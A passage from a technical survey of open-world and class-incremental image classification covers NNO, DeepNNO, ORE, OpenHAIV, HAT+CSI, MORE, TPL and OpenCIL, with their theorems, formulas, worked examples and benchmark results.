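$$\mu_y \leftarrow \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\mu_y + \frac{1}{n}\,x$$

The system updates the matrix $W$ with one small gradient step that makes the correct label more probable. It stores the means as averages of the original features and applies the current $W$ whenever it measures a distance, so the old means remain usable after the update.

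The first experiment started with 20 ImageNet classes and added ten at a time, without any unknown classes in the test. These are the accuracies of the nearest class mean classifier:

| Metric | 50 classes | 500 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the initial classes | 32% | 9% | 6% |
| Updated with each image | 42% | 24% | 19% |
| Trained on all classes together | 44% | 19% | 14% |

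With 1,000 classes, updating the metric tripled accuracy and, surprisingly, did better than training on all classes together. De Rosa and colleagues took the other two rows from an earlier paper, so some of the advantage may come from differences in training rather than from the updates.

For rejection, they replace NNO's score with a confidence between 0 and 1 that falls with distance:

$$C_y(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{d_W(x,\mu_y)}{2\theta}\right)$$

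Here $d_W$ is the squared distance after applying $W$, and $\theta$ is a running average of distances to all class means. The threshold is the average confidence that training images have received for their correct class since the last new class arrived. When another class arrives, the threshold returns to 0 and the averaging restarts. The system then rejects nothing until the next labelled image, because the confidence is always above 0. Later the threshold may be quite strict, because many known images receive below-average confidence for their own class. Some of these are still accepted, but under the wrong label, because they are closer to the mean of another class.

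A second experiment simulated a stream of images in 40 segments. Each of the first 20 segments introduced five known and five unknown classes, and each class disappeared 20 segments later. The system had to label each image before learning the correct answer. De Rosa and colleagues measured the harmonic mean of its accuracy on known classes and its rejection rate on unknown ones. A system with 80% accuracy that rejects 20% of unknown images scores 32%, so good classification can't make up for poor rejection.

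Online updates improved this score, but the average confidence of online NNO was nearly the same for known and unknown images, so a better threshold would hardly have helped. Confidence levels also drifted during the stream, so a threshold fixed at the start would have become unsuitable even if the two groups had been well separated. Another method did better by covering each class with many small balls instead of representing it by a single mean. Each ball has its own radius, which shrinks when the system makes mistakes inside it. With these local radii, the confidences of known and unknown images were clearly different.

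### DeepNNO

*Knowledge is Never Enough* (Mancini, Karaoguz et al., 2019) replaced the fixed features with a neural network that continues to learn as classes arrive. Its method, DeepNNO, scores an image by its distance to each class mean in the network's feature space and rejects it if every score is at or below a threshold. Changes to the features during training can make the means out of date, a problem that the online version of NNO doesn't have.

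DeepNNO uses three measures against this. It stores 2,000 old images, choosing those closest to their class means, and draws 40% of each training batch from them. It adds a loss that keeps the new network's features close to the old network's. And it updates each mean with every batch:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{n_k\,\mu_k + n_B\,\mu_B}{n_k+n_B}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images of class $k$ the network has processed so far, and $n_B$ and $\mu_B$ are the number and average for the current batch. The formula gives the old mean a lot of weight. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the initial training went through them 120 times, so $n_k$ reaches 60,000. Taken literally, the formula would move the mean less than 0.2% of the way towards the average of another 100 images. Because the mean moves so little, it is important that the features don't move far either.

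The threshold also follows the data, as a running average of the scores that training images get for their correct class. Wrongly rejected images count three times as much as accepted ones. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and two images score 0.8 and 0.4, the second is wrongly rejected, and the weighted average is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The extra weight lowers the threshold, so the detector rejects fewer images. On known classes, DeepNNO was nearly as accurate as a version that never rejects, so it seldom rejected known images.

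Mancini and colleagues started with 20 classes of CIFAR-100, added 30 more in steps and kept the other 50 as unknown. They gave NNO the features of the network trained on the first 20 classes. When the test included unknown classes, DeepNNO was 9 percentage points more accurate than NNO on average and almost 15 points more accurate after the last step. The growing difference supports the view that features learned from the initial classes become less suitable as the set of known classes grows.

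They also tried to reduce the labelling work. When DeepNNO rejects an object, the system sends its picture to Google Image Search, which returns a keyword. A person checks the keyword and supplies the right name if it is wrong, and the system then downloads images for that name from the web. With about 2,000 web images per class, DeepNNO's lead over NNO shrank to 3.5 points on average and just over 5 at the end. The lead was also modest on Core50, a set of everyday objects filmed from a first-person viewpoint, whose images look quite different from web pictures. In a demonstration on a two-armed robot, the system flagged a red hammer as unknown and then learned to recognise hammers.

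### Rejected inputs as training data

In the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments, the images of each new class came from a labelled training set, so the detector did not affect which images the classifier received. In a deployed system, the new class would consist of images that the detector rejected, so its errors would carry over into the training data.

If a detector misses some members of a new class, the ones it rejects are a biased sample of that class. In the earlier example with cats and trucks, suppose dogs appear at (1.1, 1.1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The first is within 2 units of the cat mean, so NNO accepts it as a cat and nobody reviews it. The other two give a dog mean of (2.5, 2.5). The first dog is 1.98 units from that mean and 1.56 from the cat mean, so NNO still labels it a cat after the dog class is added. If all three dogs had reached the labeller, the dog mean would have been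 (2.03, 2.03), only 1.32 units from the first dog, and NNO would have labelled it correctly.

False rejections cause the opposite problem. Suppose ten rejected images include seven dogs with an average position of (2, 2) and three unusual cats at about (−2, −1), which is 2.24 units from the cat mean. If the system treats all ten as one new class, its mean is

$$0.7 \times (2,\,2) + 0.3 \times (-2,\,-1) = (0.8,\,1.1)$$

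An ordinary cat at (0.6, 0.8) is 1.0 from the cat mean but 0.36 from the new dog mean, so NNO now labels it "dog". The second dog from the table, at (2.5, 3), is 2.55 from the new dog mean, so NNO rejects it again. With the correct dog mean of (2, 2), NNO would have labelled both correctly. The three cats have caused errors on a known class as well as the new one, even though no old parameter has changed.

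The share of flagged inputs that belong to known classes can be higher than three in ten. It was 61% in the earlier example with 950 known and 50 unknown inputs. A person who checks every image can remove these inputs, and can even use them to improve the old class means, but this takes time. These inputs cause damage when people check only a sample or when an algorithm does the sorting.

### Open-world object detection

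In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Unknown classes are harder to handle in this setting because the training images already contain them. If a street scene has labelled cars and unlabelled traffic lights, an ordinary detector learns to treat the traffic lights as background, but an open-world detector should flag them.

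ORE builds on a standard object detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. It uses the highest-scoring proposed regions that don't overlap a labelled object as training examples for an "unknown" class. It keeps an average feature vector for each class, including "unknown", and trains the network to bring objects close to their own class's average and push them away from the others. It also computes each object's energy from the logits. On a validation set with labelled known and unknown objects, it fits one Weibull distribution to the energies of the known objects and another to those of the unknown ones. In use, it labels an object unknown if the object's energy is more probable under the second distribution.

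The benchmark starts with 20 known classes and adds 20 more in each of three steps. After each step, ORE trains briefly on a balanced set with at least 50 stored examples per class to limit forgetting. These are some results for the first two steps, where mean average precision measures how well a system finds and names known objects.

| | Ordinary object detector | ORE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 classes: unknown objects labelled as known | 13,396 | 8,234 |
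| 20 classes: mean average precision | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 40 classes: unknown objects labelled as known | 12,497 | 7,772 |
| 40 classes: mean average precision | 37.5% | 39.0% |

For 40 classes, the ordinary detector also trained on stored examples. When Joseph and colleagues stored 100 examples per class instead of 50, precision hardly changed, but ORE labelled 11,065 unknown objects as known, up from 7,772. They therefore chose 50.

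Most of the improvement on unknown objects comes from the energy step. Without it, ORE with 20 classes mislabelled 12,064 unknown objects, so the other components account for about a quarter of the reduction from 13,396 to 8,234. The energy step is also the step that uses labelled unknown objects, although under the paper's own definition, a system should identify unknown objects without explicit supervision.

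Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, called the resulting gains misleading. In their view, training and validation data should contain labels only for known classes. They compared ORE with and without the energy step on a new benchmark with 20 known classes at the start. It found and correctly flagged 7.8% of unknown objects with the step and 3.5% without it. They split this recall into two factors:

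$$\text{recall} = \text{share located} \times \text{share of located objects labelled "unknown"}$$

The factors were 20.4% and 38.0% with the energy step, and 20.7% and 16.7% without it. The labelled unknown objects therefore helped ORE classify the objects it had located, but not locate more of them. It missed about four fifths of the unknown objects either way.

*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) adds that, besides fitting the two distributions, ORE kept training its network on the validation set. Without this extra training, ORE labelled many known objects as unknown in the paper's experiments, and its precision on known classes fell to 54.0%, against 58.5% for an ordinary object detector. Later work, including *PROB* (2022) and *Open World DETR* (2022), compares new methods with ORE without the energy step.

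The criticism is right about the benchmark, because the labelled unknown objects came from the same classes used as unknown in the test. A deployed system could still use labelled unknown objects to help set a threshold, because people who review rejected objects will find many that aren't worth adding as classes. A fair evaluation would use some unknown classes for validation and different ones for testing, as OpenOOD does. NNO avoids the problem by using some of its initial classes as stand-ins for unknown ones.

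Recall of unknown objects has since risen a lot. *Open World DETR* reports 7.5%, 6.2% and 5.7% for an earlier method in the first three steps of ORE's benchmark, while *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) reports 50.1%, 41.9% and 46.3%. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, 2026) gives known and unknown objects separate parts of the feature space and compares an object's energy in the two. Earlier energy methods considered only the known classes, so they had difficulty distinguishing unknown objects from background.

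These figures tell us little about how much work the labeller would have. As *NEST* (2026) points out, recall doesn't fall when a system flags a region that contains no annotated object, so a system that covered the image with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes would find almost every unknown object. A labeller would then have to look through all the boxes. Researchers still use recall because many real objects in the test images have no annotation, and a measure of precision would count correct flags on them as errors.

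Some methods give the labeller more information. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (2025) arranges classes in a hierarchy and assigns an unfamiliar object to a broader category when no specific class fits. The labeller could then, for example, review unknown animals separately from unknown vehicles.

### OpenHAIV: clustering instead of labelling

Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHAIV*, tested using an algorithm to do the sorting. Their system first uses an OOD detector to select images that seem to belong to unknown classes. It then groups these images by their features, using a clustering method such as k-means, and treats the groups as new classes. Finally, it fine-tunes the classifier on the new classes with a class-incremental learning method. The number of groups must be set before running k-means, but in practice nobody knows how many new classes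 the rejected images contain.

The experiment used satellite and aerial images from 189 classes. The classifier first learned 94 classes with correct labels and reached an accuracy of 91.3%. It then received unlabelled images from a mixture of known and unknown classes, from which it was supposed to learn the other 95. These are the accuracies afterwards for three detectors and three ways of limiting forgetting:

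| Detector | LwF | EWC | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Maximum logit | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

LwF trains the new network to match the old one's outputs, EWC limits changes to important weights, and iCaRL stores old examples. The ViM detector combines features and logits.

If the original classifier had learned no new classes and kept its 91.3% accuracy on the first 94, it would have scored about $94/189 \times 91.3\% = 45\%$ on all 189, assuming equal numbers of test images per class. Seven of the nine combinations scored lower than that, so updating the classifier usually reduced its overall accuracy. Even the best combination gained only about six points.

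Xiang and colleagues blame noise in the new classes, meaning that some of the images selected for them don't belong. Their detector results make this plausible. The maximum logit was 90.6% accurate on known-class images and 63.9% accurate on unknown-class images. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether these are the shares correctly accepted and rejected. If they are, 13% of the rejected images would belong to known classes when both kinds are equally common, and 57% would when known-class images are nine times as common. The detector would also have missed 36% of the unknown-class images, so those images would never have reached the clustering step.

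Forgetting and clustering errors must have contributed as well, and the experiment doesn't separate the three causes. Unexpectedly, the best detector depended on the learning method. With iCaRL, replacing the maximum logit with ViM lowered the final accuracy by 17.5 points, while with EWC, ViM was the best of the three. A developer who picked the detector and the learning method separately could end up with a poor combination. To measure how much the false rejections lowered the final accuracy, one could repeat the experiment with the same rejected images but have a person remove those from known classes before the clustering.

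## HAT+CSI: an incremental classifier built from OOD detectors

HAT+CSI uses OOD detectors as the class-incremental learner, whereas OpenHAIV runs a detector first and a learner afterwards. HAT+CSI trains one detector for each task, meaning each group of classes learned together, and labels an image by comparing the detectors' outputs. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, basing it on theorems that link incremental learning to OOD detection. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorems to inputs from classes the classifier has never learned.

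### Choosing the task and choosing the class

Suppose a classifier learned cats and trucks as its first task and dogs and airplanes as its second. To label a photo of a dog correctly, it has to choose the second task over the first, and then dog over airplane. Choosing the class within a task is usually easy. Researchers study this separately as task-incremental learning, in which the user supplies the task of every test input, and several methods do it with almost no forgetting. Choosing the task is harder because the network never trained on dogs and cats together.

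For class $j$ of task $k$, the probability factors into the two choices:

$$P(k,j \mid x) = P(j \mid x,k)\;P(k \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives the second task a probability of 0.9, and dog a probability of 0.99 within that task, the overall probability of dog is 0.891.

Kim and colleagues measure each choice by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Let $H_{WP}(x)$ be the loss for choosing the class within the correct task, $H_{TP}(x)$ the loss for choosing the task, and $H_{CIL}(x)$ the loss for the whole decision. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so $H_{CIL} = H_{WP} + H_{TP}$. For the dog, this is 0.010 + 0.105 = 0.115. This sum gives Theorem 1, which states that if $H_{TP}(x) \le \delta$ and $H_{WP}(x) \le \epsilon$, then $H_{CIL}(x) \le \epsilon + \delta$.

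Theorem 2 brings in the detectors. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, $k_0$ the correct one, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that the detector for task $k$ assigns to $x$ belonging to that task. Unlike the probabilities $P(k \mid x)$, the outputs $q_k$ don't have to add up to 1. The loss of detector $k$ is

$$H_{OOD,k}(x) = \begin{cases} -\log q_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } k\\ -\log\,(1-q_k(x)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

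The theorem has two directions. First, suppose a classifier chooses tasks with a loss of at most $\delta$. If we use its probability for each task as the output of that task's detector, we get $T$ detectors, each with a loss of at most $\delta$. For the correct task, the detector's loss equals the classifier's. For any other task, the probability of "not this task" includes the whole probability of the correct task, so the detector's loss can't be larger than the classifier's.

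Second, suppose each detector $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$. Dividing each output by the total, $P(k \mid x) = q_k(x)/\sum_i q_i(x)$, turns the detectors into a task chooser with

$$H_{TP}(x) \le e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(1-e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

This holds because the correct detector's output is at least $e^{-\delta_{k_0}}$ and every other output is at most $1-e^{-\delta_k}$. By Theorem 3, if the within-task loss $H_{WP}(x)$ is also at most $\epsilon$, then $H_{CIL}(x)$ is at most $\epsilon$ plus the bound above.

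Theorem 4 gives a converse. If $H_{CIL}(x) \le \eta$, then there are a within-task predictor, a task chooser and a detector for each task whose losses are all at most $\eta$. All of these can be derived from the classifier. The probability of the correct task is the sum over its classes, so it is at least as large as the probability of the correct class. The within-task probability is the class probability divided by the task probability, so it is also at least as large as the class probability. The detectors then follow from Theorem 2.

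Kim and colleagues conclude that good detection and good within-task prediction are necessary and sufficient for good incremental classification. However, their theorems bound the loss, so a better detector lowers the maximum possible loss but doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

### How much the bound guarantees

If every detector has a loss of at most 0.05, each gives the right answer a probability of at least 95.1%. The bound on the task-choice loss is then

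$$e^{0.05}\,(1-e^{-0.05})\,T \approx 0.051\,T$$

or 0.51 for ten tasks and 1.03 for twenty. In terms of probability, the correct task gets at least 60% with ten tasks and 36% with twenty. These figures are pessimistic. In the worst case that the assumption allows, the correct detector outputs 0.951 and each of the others 0.049, which gives the correct task 68% of the total with ten tasks and 51% with twenty.

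Even in that worst case, the classifier would choose the right task, since 0.951 is above 0.049. If every detector's loss on an input is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the correct detector's output is above one half and all the others are below, no matter how many tasks there are. The number of tasks matters in practice because real detectors have large losses on some inputs. If each wrong detector independently had a 2% chance of producing a higher output than the correct one, the classifier would choose the wrong task for 17% of inputs with ten tasks and 32% with twenty.

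### Assumptions behind the theorems

The theorems require each input to belong to exactly one class and one task. Adding a new class satisfies this requirement, but splitting an old class may not. If an early task includes "dog" and a later one "poodle", both detectors should accept a photograph of a poodle. If both output 0.95, neither task would get more than half of the probability. Kim and colleagues cover the simpler case of a class that reappears in later data by counting the new images as additional training data for the old task.

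The theorems also describe a classifier that is already trained. They don't explain how to train one or prevent forgetting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems give no guidance on how to achieve good OOD detection.

Ordinary incremental classification needs only "closed-world" detection, in which each detector has to reject the classes of the other learned tasks but not unknown classes. Suppose three detectors correctly reject a photograph from a new class, with outputs of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing each output by the total gives task probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, which no longer show that every detector rejected the image. Softmax has the same problem when the three-class network is given a picture of a dog.

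The 2023 extension adds an "unknown" option, whose weight is the product of all the rejections:

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{\prod_k (1-q_k(x))}{\sum_k q_k(x) + \prod_k (1-q_k(x))}$$

For the three outputs above, this gives "unknown" a probability of 96%. Versions of all four theorems then hold for the enlarged problem, but under a much stronger condition, because the detectors' losses must now be small on classes for which nobody has training data. The guarantee is also weaker. With losses of at most 0.05, the bound for inputs from new classes is 0.80 with ten tasks and 2.65 with twenty, because the rejection probabilities are multiplied and twenty probabilities of 95.1% give a product of only 37%.

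So good incremental accuracy is evidence that a classifier can tell its own tasks apart, but the theorems don't imply that it can reject classes outside all of those tasks.

### How HAT+CSI works

HAT, short for "hard attention to the task", prevents forgetting. For each task, it learns a mask with a value close to 0 or 1 for every neuron, and multiplies the neuron's output by that value. Neurons with a value near 1 are the ones the task uses. When the network trains on a later task, HAT scales the update to the weight $w_{ij}$ between neurons $i$ and $j$:

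$$\nabla w_{ij}' = \left(1-\min(a_i,\,a_j)\right)\nabla w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two neurons' highest mask values across all earlier tasks. If earlier tasks used both neurons, the update is practically zero. The new task can still use those neurons, but it can't change the connection between them. A penalty favors reusing old neurons over occupying free ones, because the network loses its capacity to learn once earlier tasks occupy all its neurons. Each task also has its own final layer.

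Masks keep an old task's features from changing, so any statistics computed from those features stay valid. In earlier methods, the stored class means became outdated as the features changed.

CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", is the detector. It first makes two altered copies of each training image by flipping, recolouring and cropping. It then rotates each copy by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives eight images in total. CSI treats each rotation of a class as a separate class, so a task with ten classes has forty during training. For an image $x$ with a feature vector $z_x$ of length 1, the loss is

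$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p \in P(x)} \log \frac{e^{z_x \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{x' \ne x} e^{z_x \cdot z_{x'}/\tau}}$$

where $P(x)$ contains the other images of the same class and rotation in the batch, the sum in the denominator covers all the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes the rest apart. Rotated images serve as stand-ins for unknown inputs. To separate them from upright ones, the network needs features that it wouldn't need just to tell its own classes apart. This addresses the weakness of the three-class network, whose features had no reason to distinguish dogs from cats.

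After this step, CSI freezes the features and trains a linear layer on all classes and rotations. At test time, it processes the image in all four rotations and, for each class, averages the logits of the four matching outputs.

To label an image, HAT+CSI computes each task's logits under that task's mask and chooses the class with the highest logit across all tasks. In the terms of Theorem 2, each task's detector is its maximum logit, converted into a probability. This works only if the logits of different tasks are on similar scales, which separate training doesn't ensure. For example, if an image gets a logit of 5 from its own task, where 5 is typical, and a 6 from another task whose own images typically get a 12, HAT+CSI chooses the wrong task. A calibrated version therefore replaces each task's logits $f_k$ with $\alpha_k f_k + \beta_k$ and fits the two constants on a few saved images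 from all tasks.

Kim and colleagues also combined CSI with SupSup, which leaves a network's initial weights unchanged and selects a subset of them for each task.

### Accuracy and detection

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each task, AUROC measures how well that task's logits separate its own test images from those of all other learned tasks, and the table gives the average over tasks. HAT and the uncalibrated HAT+CSI save no old images. The calibrated version and the three replay methods at the top of the table save 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets.

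| | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: iCaRL | 63.4% | 51.4% | 47.8% | 37.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy: BiC | 61.4% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy: DER++ | 66.0% | 53.7% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy: HAT | 62.7% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 38.5% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy: HAT+CSI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
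| Accuracy: HAT+CSI, calibrated | 88.0% | 65.2% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 47.6% |
| AUROC: HAT | 82.5% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| AUROC: HAT+CSI | 91.2% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

HAT+CSI did better than the replay methods on all five sequences without saving any images. On handwritten digits, where iCaRL already reached 96.0%, HAT+CSI had no clear advantage. It scored 94.4% before calibration and 96.9% after.

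CSI improves both the choice of class within each task and the choice of task, so only part of the gain over HAT comes from better detection. With ten tasks on CIFAR-100, within-task accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0%. Among images classified correctly within their task, the share for which the classifier also chose the right task rose from 49% to 69% (overall accuracy divided by within-task accuracy). If that share had stayed at 49%, better within-task prediction would have raised overall accuracy to only 45%, so about 18 of the 22 points gained came from choosing the task better.

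CSI also alters its training images much more heavily than the other methods. Kim and colleagues tested whether this explains the gain by applying the same alterations to three of the strongest baselines, which made them worse. BiC's average accuracy over the five sequences fell from 47.7% to 35.8%, and DER++'s fell from 46.5% to 18.4%. They argue that the additional images cause more weight updates and therefore more forgetting, which HAT's masks prevent.

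Dividing the same 100 classes into twenty tasks instead of ten lowered the accuracy of HAT+CSI from 63.3% to 54.6%, as the bound would suggest. AUROC rose by two points and within-task accuracy by 2.3, so each detector was slightly better, but the classifier had to compare twice as many of them. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to add classes one at a time.

AUROC compares one detector's scores on different images, but the classifier chooses a task by comparing different detectors' scores on one image, so AUROC doesn't measure how well it chooses. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, LwF had an AUROC of 88.3%, higher than HAT+CSI's, but an accuracy of only 45.3%. The paper attributes this to a strong bias towards recent tasks. The researchers also tested whether accuracy and AUROC change together by applying ODIN, which refines the softmax score without retraining the classifier. The two moved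 in the same direction for 12 of 13 methods on the same CIFAR-100 sequence, but for only 9 of 13 on CIFAR-10. In the most extreme case, a replay method called HAL, AUROC fell from 86.2% to 76.3% while accuracy rose from 32.8% to 44.8%.

### Rejecting classes from outside all the tasks

In these AUROC figures, every "unknown" image belongs to another task that the classifier has learned. Kim and colleagues tested entirely new classes with MORE, a different method from the same paper. MORE uses a transformer pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes. The researchers excluded the other 389, which resembled classes in the test datasets, so that the transformer wouldn't have already learned the "unknown" classes. The transformer stays frozen, and only small added modules learn the tasks, with HAT masks protecting these modules.

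MORE applies the idea of outlier exposure within the classifier. It adds a "none of these" output to each task's final layer and trains that output on saved images from earlier tasks. A cat can then be a known class for the classifier as a whole and an outlier for the task with dogs. Because early tasks have few or no saved images to use as outliers when they are first learned, on the CIFAR sequences MORE retrains the final layers of all earlier tasks after each new one, using images of the new classes as outliers.

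At test time, MORE ignores the additional output and multiplies each class probability by a distance factor:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{k,\,j}\; P(j \mid x,k)\,s_k(x), \qquad s_k(x) = \max_{j}\frac{1}{d_k(x,\mu_{k,j})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance in the features of task $k$, and $\mu_{k,j}$ is the mean of class $j$. The highest product is also the score for rejecting unknown images.

The researchers tested rejection after each task by treating the classes of all later tasks as unknown, and they averaged the resulting AUROCs. All methods in the following table used the same pretrained transformer, and the figures are averages over the five sequences.

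| Method | Accuracy after the last task | AUROC against later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| PASS | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| DER++ | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| HAT | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| MUC | 58.8% | 81.0% |

MORE was almost nine points more accurate than HAT but only 1.7 points better at rejecting new classes. MUC, the least accurate method in the table, was second best at rejection. These results support the distinction between closed-world and open-world detection, since the ability to tell learned tasks apart carried over only weakly to new classes. MORE's small lead in rejection may also come partly from the scoring rule, because the baselines used the maximum softmax probability and MORE used its distance-weighted score.

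The researchers also tested images from other datasets after the last task. With ten known classes from CIFAR-10, MORE had an AUROC of 95.6% for LSUN scenes and 89.6% for CIFAR-100 images. With 200 known classes from Tiny ImageNet, it had 83.0% for LSUN and 80.2% for CIFAR-100. The AUROC was lower with more known classes, but the two classifiers had also learned from different images.

MORE depends little on the number of saved images. Halving the buffer lowered its average accuracy from 71.6% to 71.4%, while DER++'s fell from 66.9% to 62.2%. A plausible reason is that MORE uses the saved images only as examples of what doesn't belong to a task, whereas DER++ needs them to stay accurate on the old classes.

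### TPL: comparing each task with the others

A general OOD detector has to work without knowing which unknown classes will appear, but this restriction is unnecessary when choosing between learned tasks. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out that the "unknown" inputs for one task are the inputs of the others, and that saved images provide examples of them. Their method, TPL, therefore measures how much better an image fits one task than it fits the rest.

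Let $p_t(x)$ be the density of inputs from task $t$ and $p_{\bar t}(x)$ the density of inputs from all the other learned tasks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given rate of false rejections compares the ratio $p_t(x)/p_{\bar t}(x)$ with a threshold. Lin and colleagues prove that this test also maximises AUROC. In their example, both densities are normal with mean 0, but task $t$ has variance 1 and the others have variance 0.01. At 0, $p_{\bar t}$ is ten times as high as $p_t$, yet a detector that uses only $p_t$ would rate 0 as the most typical point of task $t$, because $p_t$ is highest there. A point at 1 almost certainly comes from task $t$, even though $p_t$ is lower there.

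TPL approximates the logarithm of the ratio in feature space and combines it with the maximum logit:

$$S_t(x) = \log\left(e^{\beta_1 S_{\text{ML},t}(x)} + e^{\beta_2 M_t(x) + d_t(x)}\right)$$

The term $S_{\text{ML},t}$ is the maximum logit of task $t$, and $M_t$ is the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance to the task's nearest class mean. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ bring these two terms to a similar scale. The last term, $d_t$, is the distance to the fifth-nearest saved image from the other tasks, so inputs far from the other tasks score higher. A softmax over the scores of all tasks gives $P(t \mid x)$. As in MORE, HAT masks prevent forgetting, and saved images from earlier tasks train an additional output in each new task.

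With the same pretrained transformer and the same five sequences, TPL reached an average accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 71.6% for MORE and 81.3% for training on all classes at once. Adding only the likelihood ratio to HAT raised accuracy from 63.4% to 71.3%, adding only the maximum logit raised it to 68.7%, and adding both raised it to 76.2%.

Without pretraining, TPL averaged 57.5%, better than all 14 methods in the paper's comparison. But the comparison left out HAT+CSI, which had averaged 59.7% on the same sequences with the same type of network. Lin and colleagues excluded it because its contrastive training doesn't work well with a pretrained model, but that reason doesn't apply to the comparison without pretraining. Better-trained detectors can apparently make up for a simpler way of choosing the task.

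The paper's strongest evidence for the link between detection and incremental accuracy is a separate experiment in which Lin and colleagues combined HAT with each of 20 existing detection methods. They chose the task whose detector gave the highest score. Within-task accuracy was nearly the same for all 20 methods, so differences in overall accuracy came almost entirely from how well each method chose the task. The correlation between AUROC and overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across the five sequences, and each additional point of AUROC was associated with 1.5 to 3.4 more points of accuracy.

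In the same experiment, ViM, a detector that does not use saved images, had an average accuracy of 72.1%, slightly above MORE. Its statistics come from each task's training data, and the masks keep them valid as later tasks are learned. The maximum logit, which needs no statistics, reached 69.0%. The nearest-neighbour score reached only 57.5% because it had to use the few saved images instead of the full training set. TPL's use of saved images added about four points over ViM.

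TPL's specialisation could be a disadvantage when a wholly new class appears. An image of that class may be far from the saved images of every task, which raises $d_t$ for all of them. Suppose a typical known image has $\beta_2 M_t = 1.0$ and $d_t = 0.8$. An unfamiliar image with values of 0.7 and 1.1 fits the task less well but gets the same total of 1.8. The ratio is the right test for choosing between learned tasks, but it may be a poor test of whether an image belongs to any of them. The paper's AUROC figures don't settle this, because the paper counts only the other learned tasks as unknown.

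### The cost of another task

| Method | Saved images | What grows with each task | Unknown images in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT+CSI | none, or up to 2,000 for calibration | masks and final layers | other learned tasks |
| MORE | 200 or 2,000 | masks, final layers, class means and covariances | later tasks and other datasets |
| HAT with ViM | none | masks, final layers and feature statistics | other learned tasks |
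| TPL | 200 or 2,000 | masks, final layers, class means and covariances | other learned tasks |

The additional storage is modest. In TPL, each class mean has 384 numbers and each task's covariance matrix has 147,456. The matrices for twenty tasks therefore contain 2.9 million numbers, compared with 21.6 million for the transformer. The buffer has a fixed size, so each class gets a smaller share of it as the number of classes grows.

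Computation grows faster, because every task has its own mask and therefore its own features. A classifier with twenty tasks has to process each image twenty times. Lin and colleagues suggest running these passes in parallel, which takes about as long as one pass but needs twenty times the memory for features.

The methods differ in what a developer has to redo for old tasks after adding a new one. Basic HAT+CSI requires no changes, while the calibrated version needs new scaling constants for every task. MORE may retrain all the earlier final layers. In TPL, adding images of the new classes to the buffer is enough to change the scores of old tasks, because $d_t$ measures the distance to those images.

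A developer could easily retire a whole task in any of these systems by deleting that task's final layer and leaving the other detectors unchanged. MORE might reject images of the retired classes better than images of classes it had never encountered, because it used some images of the retired classes as outliers when training on the remaining tasks. Removing a single class from a task would be as hard as in an ordinary classifier.

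## OpenCIL: older classes mistaken for unknown ones

HAT's masks protect the features of old classes, so a detector's statistics stay valid when the classifier learns another task. Most incremental classifiers have no such protection, because their classes share weights that change with every task. In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how well standard detectors work on such classifiers. They found that as the number of tasks grows, the detectors more often reject images of older classes as unknown and more often accept unknown images that the classifier confidently assigns to its newest classes.

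The 2026 journal version of *OpenCIL* by Miao, Pang and colleagues reports the same two errors and proposes the same remedy as the preprint, which is the source of the figures below.

### How the benchmark works

OpenCIL combines four incremental learners with 15 detectors, making 60 combinations. All four learners keep some old images, 2,000 in total for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for ImageNet-1K. iCaRL also trains the new network to match the old one's outputs. BiC fits a small correction to the logits of the new classes after each task. WA scales down the new classes' weights so that their average length matches that of the old classes' weights. FOSTER adds a second feature network for the new classes and then compresses the two networks into one.

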